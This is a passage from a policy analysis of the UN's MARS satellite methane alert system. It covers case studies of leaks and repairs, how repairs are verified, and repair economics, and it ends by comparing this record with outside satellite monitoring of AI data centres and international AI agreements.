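In Turkmenistan, an operator failed to light a flare and the site released methane for 48 hours. Progres.Online's *Response to methane emissions in Turkmenistan* reports that the leak stopped on its own, possibly without help from the alert. The alert did prompt the state gas company, Turkmengaz, to issue a warning about proper flaring. The warning was useful, but it came from the same company that was responsible for gas production.

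Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, said that a flare on an offshore platform had been unlit for only a few hours in December 2021. Itziar Irakulis-Loitxate and Luis Guanter, two scientists who had studied the platform, told Reuters that the flare had been unlit for 17 days and cited data from two other satellites, Mexico News Daily reported. In Neuquén, the authorities could settle a similar dispute by visiting the site, but in the Mexican case the scientists could only publish their evidence.

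State ownership doesn't have to prevent regulation. Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971 and taxed the venting and flaring of gas from 2015. The IEA credits these measures with giving Norway the lowest methane intensity of any country, although the state owns most of Equinor, the country's largest producer. Norway also has strong institutions and pipelines to sell its gas, so other countries couldn't expect the same result just by copying its rules. They could more easily copy the separation between the company that runs the sites and the officials who inspect them.

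The IEA notes that a country can name several focal points, and suggests choosing bodies that already handle emergencies, such as civil protection authorities. Naming one contact in the oil company and another in an independent regulator would allow a quick response with some outside checking. This arrangement would work only if the regulator could inspect the company without the energy minister's permission.

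### Who could impose a duty

No world body can order an operator to answer IMEO, and the call for a binding agreement at COP30 has not produced one. But a small number of national laws would cover most of the largest releases. In 2024 the analytics company Kayrros identified 906 very large methane releases from oil and gas sites in 47 countries, using data from Sentinel-5P. The IEA gives these totals for the five countries with the most:

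| Country | Releases in 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan | 287 | 32% |
| United States | 190 | 21% |
| Russia | 154 | 17% |
| Algeria | 39 | 4% |
| Iran | 38 | 4% |

Together they had 78 per cent of the total. These counts depend partly on where satellites can detect methane well, and they exclude the smaller releases that make up most MARS alerts. Even so, enforceable duties in Turkmenistan and the United States alone would cover more than half of the releases on this list.

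These are also some of the places where outside pressure is least likely to work. The United States is proposing to repeal its duty. Russia, Algeria and Iran haven't joined the Global Methane Pledge, even though it is voluntary. Turkmenistan has joined, but it sells most of its gas to China, so Europe's import limit would give it little reason to act.

Algeria is a better candidate because it exports gas to Europe, and the 2030 limit could make unanswered alerts expensive for its state company. That depends on the EU keeping the limit and checking exporters' figures against independent measurements, possibly including IMEO's.

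## Whether an answer means the leak stops

A duty to answer alerts cuts emissions only if the answers lead to repairs. Mexico answered all 23 of the alerts it received in one year but had not finished fixing the worst leak in the MARS data, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*, a reprinted Guardian report. The leak came from an offshore oil and gas site and released 37 tonnes of methane an hour, or about 324,000 tonnes a year if it ran without a break.

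An alert can end in four ways, depending on whether anyone replies and whether anyone repairs the source.

| Outcome | What IMEO's records contain | How clear the record is |
|---|---|---|
| No reply, no repair | No feedback, and new plumes from the same source | Fairly clear, given enough cloud-free images |
| No reply, but a repair | No feedback, and no new plumes | Unclear, because a release that ended by itself leaves the same record |
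| Reply, no repair | Feedback, and new plumes | Fairly clear |
| Reply and repair | Feedback explaining the repair, and no new plumes | Clearest |

A satellite can show that a plume has gone but not why. A plume that stops because an operator replaced a valve without telling anyone looks the same from orbit as one that stops because scheduled maintenance ended, so MARS can't count unreported repairs.

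By early 2026, IMEO had feedback on more than 170 sources and had confirmed nearly 25 as mitigated. If all the mitigated sources were among those with feedback, they made up about one in seven. Operators didn't necessarily neglect the rest, because many replies described short releases that were already over. If, for example, 100 of the 170 replies concerned such releases, only 70 sources needed a repair, and operators had fixed more than a third of them.

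Alerts about more than 1,300 other sources received no reply, and some of those sources have surely stopped emitting. IMEO keeps monitoring the sites, so it should be able to count those that have stopped. Neither its scientists nor UNEP's 2025 report gives that number.

### The confirmed cases

| Date | Mitigated sources | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| October 2025 | 25 | 10 |
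| Spring 2026 | 41 | 11 |
| November 2026 | 46 | 13 |

UNEP dated 19 of the 25 cases and six of the ten countries to the year after November 2024, so the November 2024 figures of six cases and four countries come from subtraction. The four countries were probably Algeria, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the United States, where UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) reported action against leaks. The American leak, a small one in New Mexico, ended when someone repaired a pressure safety valve. bne IntelliNews' *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega leaks* reports that the US stopped engaging with MARS under the second Trump presidency.

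Forty-six sources are about 3 per cent of the 1,500 that IMEO had sent alerts about by early 2026, and a smaller share of the total by November. IMEO counts a source when it confirms that the leak has stopped, which can be well after it stopped. The count rose by 16 between October 2025 and spring 2026, but Baker reports that only six sources stopped in 2026. The other ten had stopped earlier.

UNEP describes the 25 cases of October 2025 as reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", so the list can include a source because IMEO confirmed a repair that the operator would have made anyway. UNEP makes a stronger claim in *Curbing greenhouse gas emissions*, part of its annual report for 2025, where it credits alerts with the repair of at least 19 leaks that together released 1,200 tonnes a day.

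That total is the sum of the estimated rates of all 19 sources, 52 tonnes an hour, multiplied by 24. But the sources did not all emit at once, or all day. The flare that blew out at Zaggut in Libya was unlit for about four hours. At Meseta Espinosa in Argentina, the operator fixed a faulty separator two days after a satellite detected the plume. Not all 19 cases were leaks that someone repaired. At Faregh-Argub in Libya, methane was escaping from tanks of oil-based drilling mud, and it stopped when the company used up the mud.

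### How IMEO confirms that a source has stopped

IMEO checks reported repairs against new images where possible, according to UNEP's *How MARS works*, but an image with no visible plume shows only that emissions have fallen below what the satellite can detect. In the Algerian desert, where conditions are close to ideal, that limit is about 0.5 tonnes an hour. A leak of 3 tonnes an hour there could shrink by more than 80 per cent and appear to have stopped, while still releasing over 4,000 tonnes a year. The limit is higher over forest or sea.

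Flares are harder to judge. *Characterization of Algerian Oil and Gas Methane Emission Point Sources from Satellites* (Raunak, Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 150 large sources over two years, found that Sentinel-2 and similar satellites detect methane from a flare only when it is unlit, because flame and smoke spoil the measurement. A flare that receives 5 tonnes of methane an hour and burns only 80 per cent of it releases a tonne an hour, but these satellites can't distinguish it from a lit flare that burns nearly all of its methane.

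An unrepaired source that emits only some of the time can also look clean by luck. If it emits a share *p* of the time, the chance of *n* clean views in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of views needed to bring this chance below 5 per cent.

| Share of time the source emits | Clean views needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |

At about one clear view a week, 14 views take more than three months and 29 take about seven. Real views aren't fully independent, since a flare that is out today is probably out tomorrow, so the wait should be longer. UNEP's accounts of individual cases don't give a minimum number of clean images. A fixed rule, with more views for sporadic sources than for persistent ones, would make the count easier to trust.

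According to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, IMEO doesn't yet count temporary fixes, or repairs that will take months or years to finish, as full mitigation. But it seems to apply this rule unevenly. Its list of mitigated cases includes the Zaggut flare, even though relighting a flare doesn't prevent the next storm from putting it out.

The operator's explanation therefore matters as much as an image showing no plume. Such an image is much stronger evidence that the leak has stopped if the operator also reports that a part broke and was replaced. The IEA notes that the check also helps governments, because IMEO can tell them whether a repair worked.

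### The Algerian leak

The satellite evidence for UNEP's best-known success is strong, but there is little detail about the repair. The source was in Hassi Messaoud, Algeria's largest and oldest oil field. UNEP's two-page account, *Satellite data to methane action*, calls the source an oil well, but other accounts describe a gas disposal facility.

IMEO analysed the site in 2024 and then searched the archives. A Landsat-5 image from 24 January 1999 showed a plume. Good images became regular only with Landsat-8 in 2013, and every good image after that also showed a plume. UNEP concludes that the source was very probably emitting continuously, at roughly 27,500 tonnes a year, or about 300,000 tonnes between October 2013 and October 2024. If the leak ran at the same rate from 1999, the total is about 700,000 tonnes.

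IMEO sent the Algerian government several alerts during 2024, but the leak continued. In September IMEO held two events in Algeria, including a methane training course, where it raised the leak directly with officials and staff of Sonatrach, the national oil company. A satellite still recorded a plume on 7 October, but on 14 October, for the first time on record, there was none. Images from several satellites have since confirmed the change.

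The timing is good evidence that the meetings mattered. The source had shown up in every good image for 11 years, then stopped within about six weeks of the meetings. If it had been equally likely to stop at any time in those years, the chance of it stopping in those six weeks would have been about 1 per cent. However, UNEP chose this case from many, and a few of the more than a thousand alerted sources will stop soon after an alert by coincidence, though not many of those would have such a long unbroken record.

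UNEP doesn't report what Sonatrach did at the site or whether Algeria replied. The case may belong in the table's row for repairs without a reply, which the response rate doesn't count. It also suggests that a conversation with the people responsible was enough to stop the leak after emailed alerts alone had not stopped it.

Reports of other old Algerian leaks are easy to confuse with this one. Unearthed's *Scientists uncover decades old methane leak in Algerian desert* (2022) described a compressor station at a different field, Hassi R'Mel, that had released methane regularly since at least 1984. The Guardian report says a leak in Algeria that had run for almost 40 years because of a faulty flare has stopped. The leak's age matches Hassi R'Mel better than Hassi Messaoud, but the report doesn't name the site.

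### Nigeria and Turkmenistan

The Nigerian case has a fuller explanation. On 22 June 2024 the EMIT instrument detected a plume in the Niger Delta, and older images showed emissions there since December 2023, at an average of 4.5 tonnes an hour. IMEO alerted the government and Eni, which ran the site, on 26 and 27 June. The Nigeria edition of UNEP's *Satellite data to methane action* reports that Eni acknowledged the alert within 12 days. A few weeks later Eni told IMEO that it had found a defective inlet scrubber on a gas compressor, shut down the compression station and replaced a ring joint. An image from 22 August showed no plume.

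Eni said the alert led it to the fault, making this one of the clearest cases of an alert having a direct effect. Within weeks, however, the facility passed to a company outside OGMP 2.0, and IMEO lost its direct contact with the operator.

Results in Turkmenistan are more mixed. The first repair, to a faulty well, came in November 2024, and eight leaks had stopped by the time of the Guardian report. Three of them were on worn pipelines in the Abadanchylyk gas field. Satellites detected two of these on 22 June 2025, and the state company Turkmengaz repaired them two days later. But IMEO had already sent an alert about one of the two in October 2024, so either nobody acted for eight months or an earlier repair failed. Repairing one spot on a worn pipeline also does little to prevent leaks elsewhere on it.

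The Guardian's sources in Turkmenistan gave much of the credit to foreign press coverage of the country's emissions in 2023, which they said pushed the government to work with outsiders. The newspaper is reporting on the effect of its own articles, which is a reason for some caution. Publicity and the alerts may both have helped, with publicity giving the government a reason to act and the alerts locating the leaks.

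Claims from inside Turkmenistan need checking against satellite data. Turkmenportal, a local news site, quotes a specialist as saying that according to MARS data "we have virtually no super-emitters" and that crews repair leaks within two to three days. He may have meant only certain sites. The Guardian report put nine of the world's 50 worst leaks in Turkmenistan, and bne IntelliNews' *Data on super-polluting plumes show Turkmenistan’s joining of Global Methane Pledge has* (2026) described the country in March as still among the worst for very large plumes. Meghan Demeter, who manages MARS, called the eight repairs a breakthrough in documented action but not yet in the amount of methane.

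Other cases on IMEO's list are weaker evidence that alerts work. The largest source to stop in early 2026 was a flare in Iraq. It stopped when the operators sent the gas to a newer facility, which they may have built for other reasons. According to UNEP's *Eye on Methane Data Platform*, a source that ranked 49th in the world in April 2026 stopped by June, soon after UNEP published the ranking. We can't tell from one case whether the publicity, an alert or an existing repair plan was responsible.

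### What the 1.2 million tonnes measures

UNRIC describes the mitigated sources as "estimated to have emitted 1.2 million tonnes" of methane, and Baker gives the period as early 2023 to spring 2026. That is the amount the 41 sources released before they stopped. UNEP's November 2026 announcement, as reprinted by Business News This Week, presented it as cuts delivered by countries and operators, equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year.

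UNEP's car comparisons fit this reading. UNEP equated 125,000 tonnes from the five newest cases with nearly 2.5 million cars, or about 20 cars per tonne. Adding the 1.2 million tonnes gives 1.325 million tonnes, or 26.5 million cars at the same rate. UNEP's total of 26 million cars therefore almost certainly represents past emissions.

Repairs could have avoided more or less methane than this, depending on how long each source would otherwise have kept emitting. The Algerian leak had run for decades, and each further year would have added 27,500 tonnes. Ten years after the repair, the saving would be several times what the leak released from early 2023 until it stopped. Relighting the Zaggut flare after four hours avoided whatever methane would have escaped had it stayed unlit, but an alert that arrives a day later can't have prompted the relighting.

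The comparison with cars also depends on the period over which warming is measured. A tonne of methane causes about 80 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 28 times as much over 100 years, because most of the methane is gone after a few decades while much of the carbon dioxide remains. UNEP's rate of 20 cars per tonne matches the 20-year factor if a car emits about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Baker uses the 100-year factor to convert the 1.2 million tonnes of methane into 33.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

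| For 1.325 million tonnes of methane | 20-year factor (80) | 100-year factor (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent carbon dioxide | 106 million tonnes | 37 million tonnes |
| Cars driven for a year | About 26 million | About 9 million |

Both columns are correct. The 20-year factor suits questions about warming over the next two decades, and slowing that warming is the main reason to cut methane. But it also makes methane's effect look larger compared with a car's, because the carbon dioxide from a car keeps warming the planet long after the methane has gone. UNEP doesn't say in its announcement which factor it used, so a reader who has seen the 33.6 million tonnes elsewhere could easily think the two figures contradict each other.

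The sources counted here differ greatly in size. The Iraqi flare had released methane equivalent to 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2023, about three-quarters of the total for the six sources that stopped in early 2026. One of the five newest cases was a failed ball valve in Alberta, which released 175 tonnes in a week in April, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions from oil and gas field*. It led to the first MARS alert about a Canadian site, so Canada's high response rate is based on very few alerts.

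Averaged over a little more than three years, 1.2 million tonnes is slightly under 0.4 million tonnes a year. The IEA estimates that very large oil and gas leaks seen by satellite released nearly 5 million tonnes in 2024, so the mitigated sources were emitting roughly 7 per cent of that amount. It estimates that fossil fuels as a whole release 124 million tonnes a year, so stopping the mitigated sources would cut that total by only about 0.3 per cent, even if every one of them would otherwise have kept emitting.

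The IEA found no sign that global methane emissions from fossil fuels fell in 2025. It did report fewer very large releases from oil and gas in Algeria and Argentina, two countries with MARS focal points. That could be an effect of the alerts, or of changes in production or national rules.

### Releases that the rules allow

IMEO's scientists say few sources have been mitigated largely because most plumes "are linked to permitted, short-duration operational events", as Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues put it. This claim is about the number of plumes, not the tonnes of methane, and it is based on the minority of cases that drew a reply. Operators also have an interest in calling a release permitted, and the inspection in Neuquén showed that a first account can be wrong.

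Brief releases can also make up most of the plumes but little of the methane. Suppose nine brief releases of 10 tonnes an hour last four hours each, and a tenth source leaks 2 tonnes an hour for a year. The nine brief releases emit 360 tonnes in total, about 2 per cent of the 17,520 tonnes from the leak. A satellite that passes every few days would also miss many of the brief ones. So even if the scientists are right about most plumes, finding and stopping the persistent sources could still prevent most of the emissions. Raunak and colleagues write that MARS gives priority to sources that emit for several days or repeatedly.

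A release can be permitted and still avoidable. Some equipment releases methane by design, but operators can replace it or capture the gas. The IEA's examples are replacing wet compressor seals with dry ones and using vapour-recovery units to capture gas that operators would otherwise vent. The rules on what is permitted also vary between countries. Norway, for example, bans non-emergency flaring.

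Emergency releases are the hardest to eliminate, because venting gas can protect workers and equipment from a dangerous build-up of pressure. Companies can still reduce how often emergencies happen and how much gas escapes unburned when they do. One company in Libya is redesigning a flare with automatic ignition and wind protection. UNEP also notes that some sites were built to vent, and that stopping them would require a rule change. For those sites, "permitted" is an accurate reply, and the government can use it to identify which rule to change.

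### Why a cheap repair may not happen

When UNEP published its first response rate, its executive director, Inger Andersen, said that stopping some leaks was "quite literally" a matter of tightening bolts. Replacing the ring joint in Nigeria was nearly that simple, but Eni had to shut down a compression station to do it, and a shutdown can make a repair expensive even when the part is cheap.

Shutting down a facility for a repair can cost much more than the repair itself. A tonne of methane contains about 52 million British thermal units (Btu) of energy. If gas sells for $3 per million Btu, a leak of one tonne an hour loses about $3,750 a day, and a $100,000 repair pays for itself in about 27 days. Suppose the facility also has to close for three days and normally sells $300,000 of gas a day. If those sales are lost, the shutdown costs $900,000, which the saved gas would take another 240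 days to cover. If the gas stays underground and the company sells it later, the cost is much lower, though a missed delivery may still bring a penalty. These prices and costs are invented to illustrate why a manager might wait for the next planned shutdown.

Low gas prices further weaken the financial case for repairs. At $0.50 per million Btu, the same $100,000 repair takes about 160 days to pay for itself. The Guardian reports that operators in Turkmenistan used to ignore leaks because the country had so much gas. If a field can produce more than its customers will buy, a leaked tonne doesn't reduce sales, and the company loses only what it cost to bring that tonne to the surface.

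A company also earns nothing from saved gas that it can't sell or use. The IEA calculates that, at 2025 prices, operators could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of fossil fuel methane a year at no net cost, assuming someone buys or uses the captured gas. Existing technology could cut nearly 85 million tonnes a year, but avoiding the remaining 50 million or so would cost more than the gas is worth. Higher prices since the conflict in the Middle East began have improved the economics of methane cuts for 2026.

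Pipelines and export terminals limit how much of the saved gas can reach markets soon. The IEA estimates that a worldwide effort to cut methane from oil and gas could free nearly 100 billion cubic metres of gas a year, but only about 15 billion could reach markets quickly, from exporters with spare capacity and from savings in importing countries. It names Turkmenistan, Algeria and Nigeria among the exporters with spare capacity. A lack of export routes is therefore a weak excuse for those countries as a whole, though a remote well may still be far from the nearest pipeline.

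Some leaking gas is hard to burn. Three of the four cases at Meseta Espinosa in Argentina involved gas with so much carbon dioxide that the flare would not stay lit. Two of the sources that stopped in early 2026 were wells whose gas was too wet to burn steadily. An operator would have to treat such gas before selling it. Where treatment costs more than the gas is worth, the operator won't profit from a repair, and a government that wants one has to charge for venting, as Neuquén does, or forbid it.

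## What the record implies for watching AI data centres from outside

Several research groups have proposed using satellites to check whether companies and countries keep to agreed limits on training AI models. No international agreement sets such limits yet, but observers already publish estimates of individual data centres' electrical and computing capacity. If an observer found something alarming, nobody would have to act on it. IMEO has been in that position with methane since 2023, so the MARS record may indicate how much outside observation of AI can achieve. Some of the researchers cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. The comparison with methane alerts is an inference, and parts of it are weak.

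### What the images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how one research organisation estimates the power of AI data centres, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Analysts find a site through news reports or images of freshly cleared land, then count the cooling equipment outside the buildings. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers can draw:

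$$\text{server power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit works out at about 212 megawatts. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates of server power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The equivalent range for the Algerian plume estimate was wider, at roughly plus or minus 50 per cent. Misidentified equipment can cause much bigger errors, though. Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

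By 18 November 2026 Epoch was tracking 96 large sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The database probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

Estimating computing power takes further assumptions. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They found four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that these could supply 286 megawatts to servers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fans in another image suggested that buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the three operating buildings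 held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Evidence that the campus serves AI came partly from Huawei's own documents, which describe servers designed for training and running large models.

Satellite images can also help check what companies announce. The data centre company Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from 3 April that shows unfinished foundations. The steel does not seem to have been close to complete until August, although Khazna may have meant something different by its statement.

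Satellite images, however, are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Researchers led from Harvard couldn't separate AI from other computing when they estimated the electricity use of 403 large American data centres, New Atlas reported in *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*. Ordinary satellite images also show much more about construction than about what goes on in a finished building, so an observer can't tell from them which model a company is training, or whether the chips are training anything at all. The companies that rent the chips also often keep their contracts secret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) argues that a power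 meter installed at the site but outside the operator's control could show that training was under way, though it tests this only on simulated data.

### Which links exist

Several steps must happen between MARS detecting a leak and anyone repairing it. The table sets out the equivalent steps for AI data centres in December 2026. Published sources describe the methane steps and the data centre steps separately, and the pairing is an inference.

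| Link | Methane alerts | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No limit in MARS, but the IEA advises treating releases above 5 tonnes an hour as urgent | None for the computing power of a site, but the EU has one for models |
| Detection | Large plumes under a clear sky | Large sites with visible cooling equipment |
| Attribution | A likely facility and operator | Often the owner, sometimes the user, not the model |
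| Addressee | A focal point, a diplomat or a member company | Nobody with the job of receiving images |
| Duty to answer | None | None |
| Follow-up | IMEO writes again and checks new images | Observers buy new images and revise their estimates |
| Publication | After 30 days | Whenever the observer chooses |

Observers of data centres can already detect and publish, but the steps in between are mostly missing. The lack of a threshold matters most, because without one an observer who finds a 286-megawatt data centre can say that it is large but not what is wrong with it.

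The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, by Epoch's figures, so 81,000 of them could pass the threshold in about 17 hours at full speed, or in just over two days at a third of full speed. An image of such a site shows that its users could have trained a model above the threshold many times over, but not whether they did.

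*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites research suggesting that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At a third of full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about two and a half weeks to pass the EU threshold. Satellites therefore can't be used to enforce a threshold that low, even if they cover large sites perfectly.

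### No authority has to act

The closest equivalent to a focal point for AI is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 90 of the EU AI Act has allowed a scientific panel to send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and reasons, and a contact point at the model's provider.

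A simple majority of the panel has to approve each alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the rules. That means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "may exercise" its powers over the company once it receives the alert. Neither the panel nor the Commission has to act. If the Commission takes certain measures, the AI Office must inform the board of national representatives.

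Epoch or another outside observer could try to persuade panel members to send an alert. It could also write to the AI Office, which does its own monitoring, according to *Recital 113* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's preamble. The office could then investigate, but the alert procedure gives the observer no right to a decision or a reply. Satellite evidence would probably work best in a case that also included documents or testimony about a particular model.

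California's 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, SB 53, comes closer to giving outsiders a reporting channel. As enacted, it lets both developers and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A picture of a large data centre also wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

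The US federal arrangements are voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order and objected to the government running the process confidentially (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

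On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described one term as "police yourselves". There is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each auditor works with the company it examines, and these four layers don't include an authority that receives observations from anyone else.

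So none of these arrangements obliges an authority to act when an outsider reports something about a data centre. The AI Office can at least choose to investigate a company under its own legal powers, while IMEO can only write again.

### Why the lesson may carry over

Most proposals for AI agreements do not rely on observation alone. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, seven include inspectors at data centres, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. Only four include a way to switch chips off remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and aerial images as a way to find hidden data centres, especially in combination with inspections.

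*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for remote sensing. The agency uses satellite images to assess what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Officials in Neuquén used a methane alert in much the same way when they inspected the site.

The MARS record suggests that an AI agreement could fail while its satellites are working well, because MARS alerts went unanswered even where detection and attribution succeeded. The AI proposals leave this problem open. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider only whether each can be solved technically and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They expect the search for hidden chips to become impossible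 first, because as the computing power needed for a violation falls, a secret site starts to look like any other building. The inference from MARS would not apply to an agreement that gave inspectors real authority from the start.

Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for the worst case also depends on that authority. If monitoring leaves doubt about what a site is doing, they propose shutting off its chips and, as a last resort, closing the whole site. One switch can cut the power to a building, but somebody needs the legal right and the political will to use it, possibly against a company that its own government wants to protect. Acting against such a company can be awkward, as the earlier cases involving state oil companies show.

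At one AI data centre, outside observation was followed by a change on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in 2024 xAI got permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35, which the federation calls a clear violation of the permits. Residents complained, xAI began to remove turbines, and in July the company got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

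Memphis had several of the missing links. The permit set a threshold that anyone could check by counting, everyone knew who ran the site, and an authority was in charge of permits. Later images confirmed the change. However, the federation credits public complaints, and its account doesn't describe an order from the regulator. The rule also concerned gas turbines, which are visible from the air, whereas an observer could not count training runs in the same way.

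### Where the comparison is weak

An official who gets a MARS alert can send someone to look for the leak, because the methane plume is itself the harm. A data centre is normally a lawful building, so learning that a site can draw 286 megawatts gives an official nothing to look for unless the law limits what may happen inside. The contrast isn't absolute. IMEO's scientists say most plumes came from permitted releases, although even these add methane to the air, and large data centres also cause harm that outsiders can estimate. The Harvard-led team put the electricity use of its 403 sites at 68 to 99 terawatt-hours a year, and Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* links this use to about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. But estimates of these harms reveal little about whether a dangerous model is in training.

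A data centre has no leak to repair, so the first useful response to an alert about one would be for the owner to declare what the site is doing. A government could require this of any site above a certain size without first deciding which training runs to forbid. The declaration would also need checking, and an image can't confirm it the way it can confirm that a methane plume has gone.

The financial incentives also differ, because repairing a leak can pay for itself through the gas it saves, while halting a training run leaves expensive chips idle. Epoch estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of server power. A 100-megawatt site would therefore have $2.6 billion of equipment, or about $1.8 million a day, assuming the equipment lasts four years. Stopping a leak of one tonne an hour would save a gas company $3,750 a day at a gas price of $3 per million Btu.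 A day's pause would cost the data centre's owner nearly 500 times that amount, though the owner could reduce the loss by giving the chips other work.

This makes the 13 per cent response rate a poor guide to how AI companies would respond, but the difference hardly helps a voluntary system. If many operators won't answer messages that could save them money, a company is even less likely to stop training because an outsider has asked it to. Answering a question is much easier than stopping, though, and the companies involved are few and well staffed, so they could probably reply to everything they received. But American oil and gas companies could have replied too, and hardly any did.

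A more serious objection is that observation may work without any reply from the company or authority concerned. Epoch publishes for everyone, including people who have their own reasons to act. In *New Look, New Tools* (2026), Cleanview, which tracks data centres by satellite, claims that investors use its data for billion-dollar decisions and that the US Senate uses its platform. This is advertising, and it doesn't show that any decision changed. But the mechanism is plausible, because a lender can refuse money for a late project and a legislator can use a published estimate to argue for a new rule.

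Governments could act on estimates of each other's computing power without any legal duty to do so. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's Horinger campus at about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. An American official could take that as evidence that export controls on chips are working, and a Chinese official could take it as a reason to build faster. Neither response would by itself make AI training safer.

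### The test-ban network

The network that monitors nuclear explosions is a test case for this objection, because it reports to states and leaves the conclusions to them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because some states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. The CTBTO, which runs the network, nevertheless collects data from more than 300 monitoring facilities and sends them to its member states. The members own the data, and each makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event.

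The CTBTO's monitoring network works well technically. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the CTBTO shared the data, according to *About the Treaty*, a page by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that takes part in the monitoring. Twelve days after the 2006 test, a station 7,500 kilometres away in Yellowknife, Canada, detected traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas (Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*). Seismic stations can locate an explosion, and a gas like this can show that it was nuclear. An outside observer can similarly locate an AI data centre, but has no equivalent way to confirm what it is being used for.

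The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea after each of its nuclear tests, though the treaty did not require states to act. This supports the claim that observation can prompt rival states to act. But North Korea had announced its tests, and several governments had their own seismic stations and intelligence, so the sanctions would probably have followed without the monitoring network. The network contributed a common set of data that no government could easily dismiss as a rival's invention. Epoch's estimates might do something similar for AI, though governments don't help produce them, as CTBTO members do with the network's data.

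The sanctions did not stop the testing quickly either. North Korea carried out five more tests after the first round of sanctions, the last of them 11 years after its first test. Observation, publicity and pressure from other states together did not make a determined government comply. The MARS record is similar in the countries that ignore most alerts, though IMEO has never had sanctions behind it.

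The treaty also provides for following up on suspicious events. Once it is in force, a state asked to clarify such an event will have 48 hours to do so, according to the CTBTO. Any member will be able to request an inspection and support the request with its own evidence, including satellite images, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains. States will still make the final judgement, but they will have a deadline for answers and a way to check them. MARS has no such deadline or way to check answers, and nor does anyone who watches AI data centres.

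The test-ban comparison is probably too optimistic for AI data centres. Any nuclear explosion breaks the ban, so there is no threshold to argue about. Most governments wanted North Korea to stop testing, whereas many want more AI data centres on their own territory. Sanctions were possible because no permanent member of the Security Council blocked them. The United States has the largest site on Epoch's list and China has Horinger, and both countries can veto a resolution against themselves.
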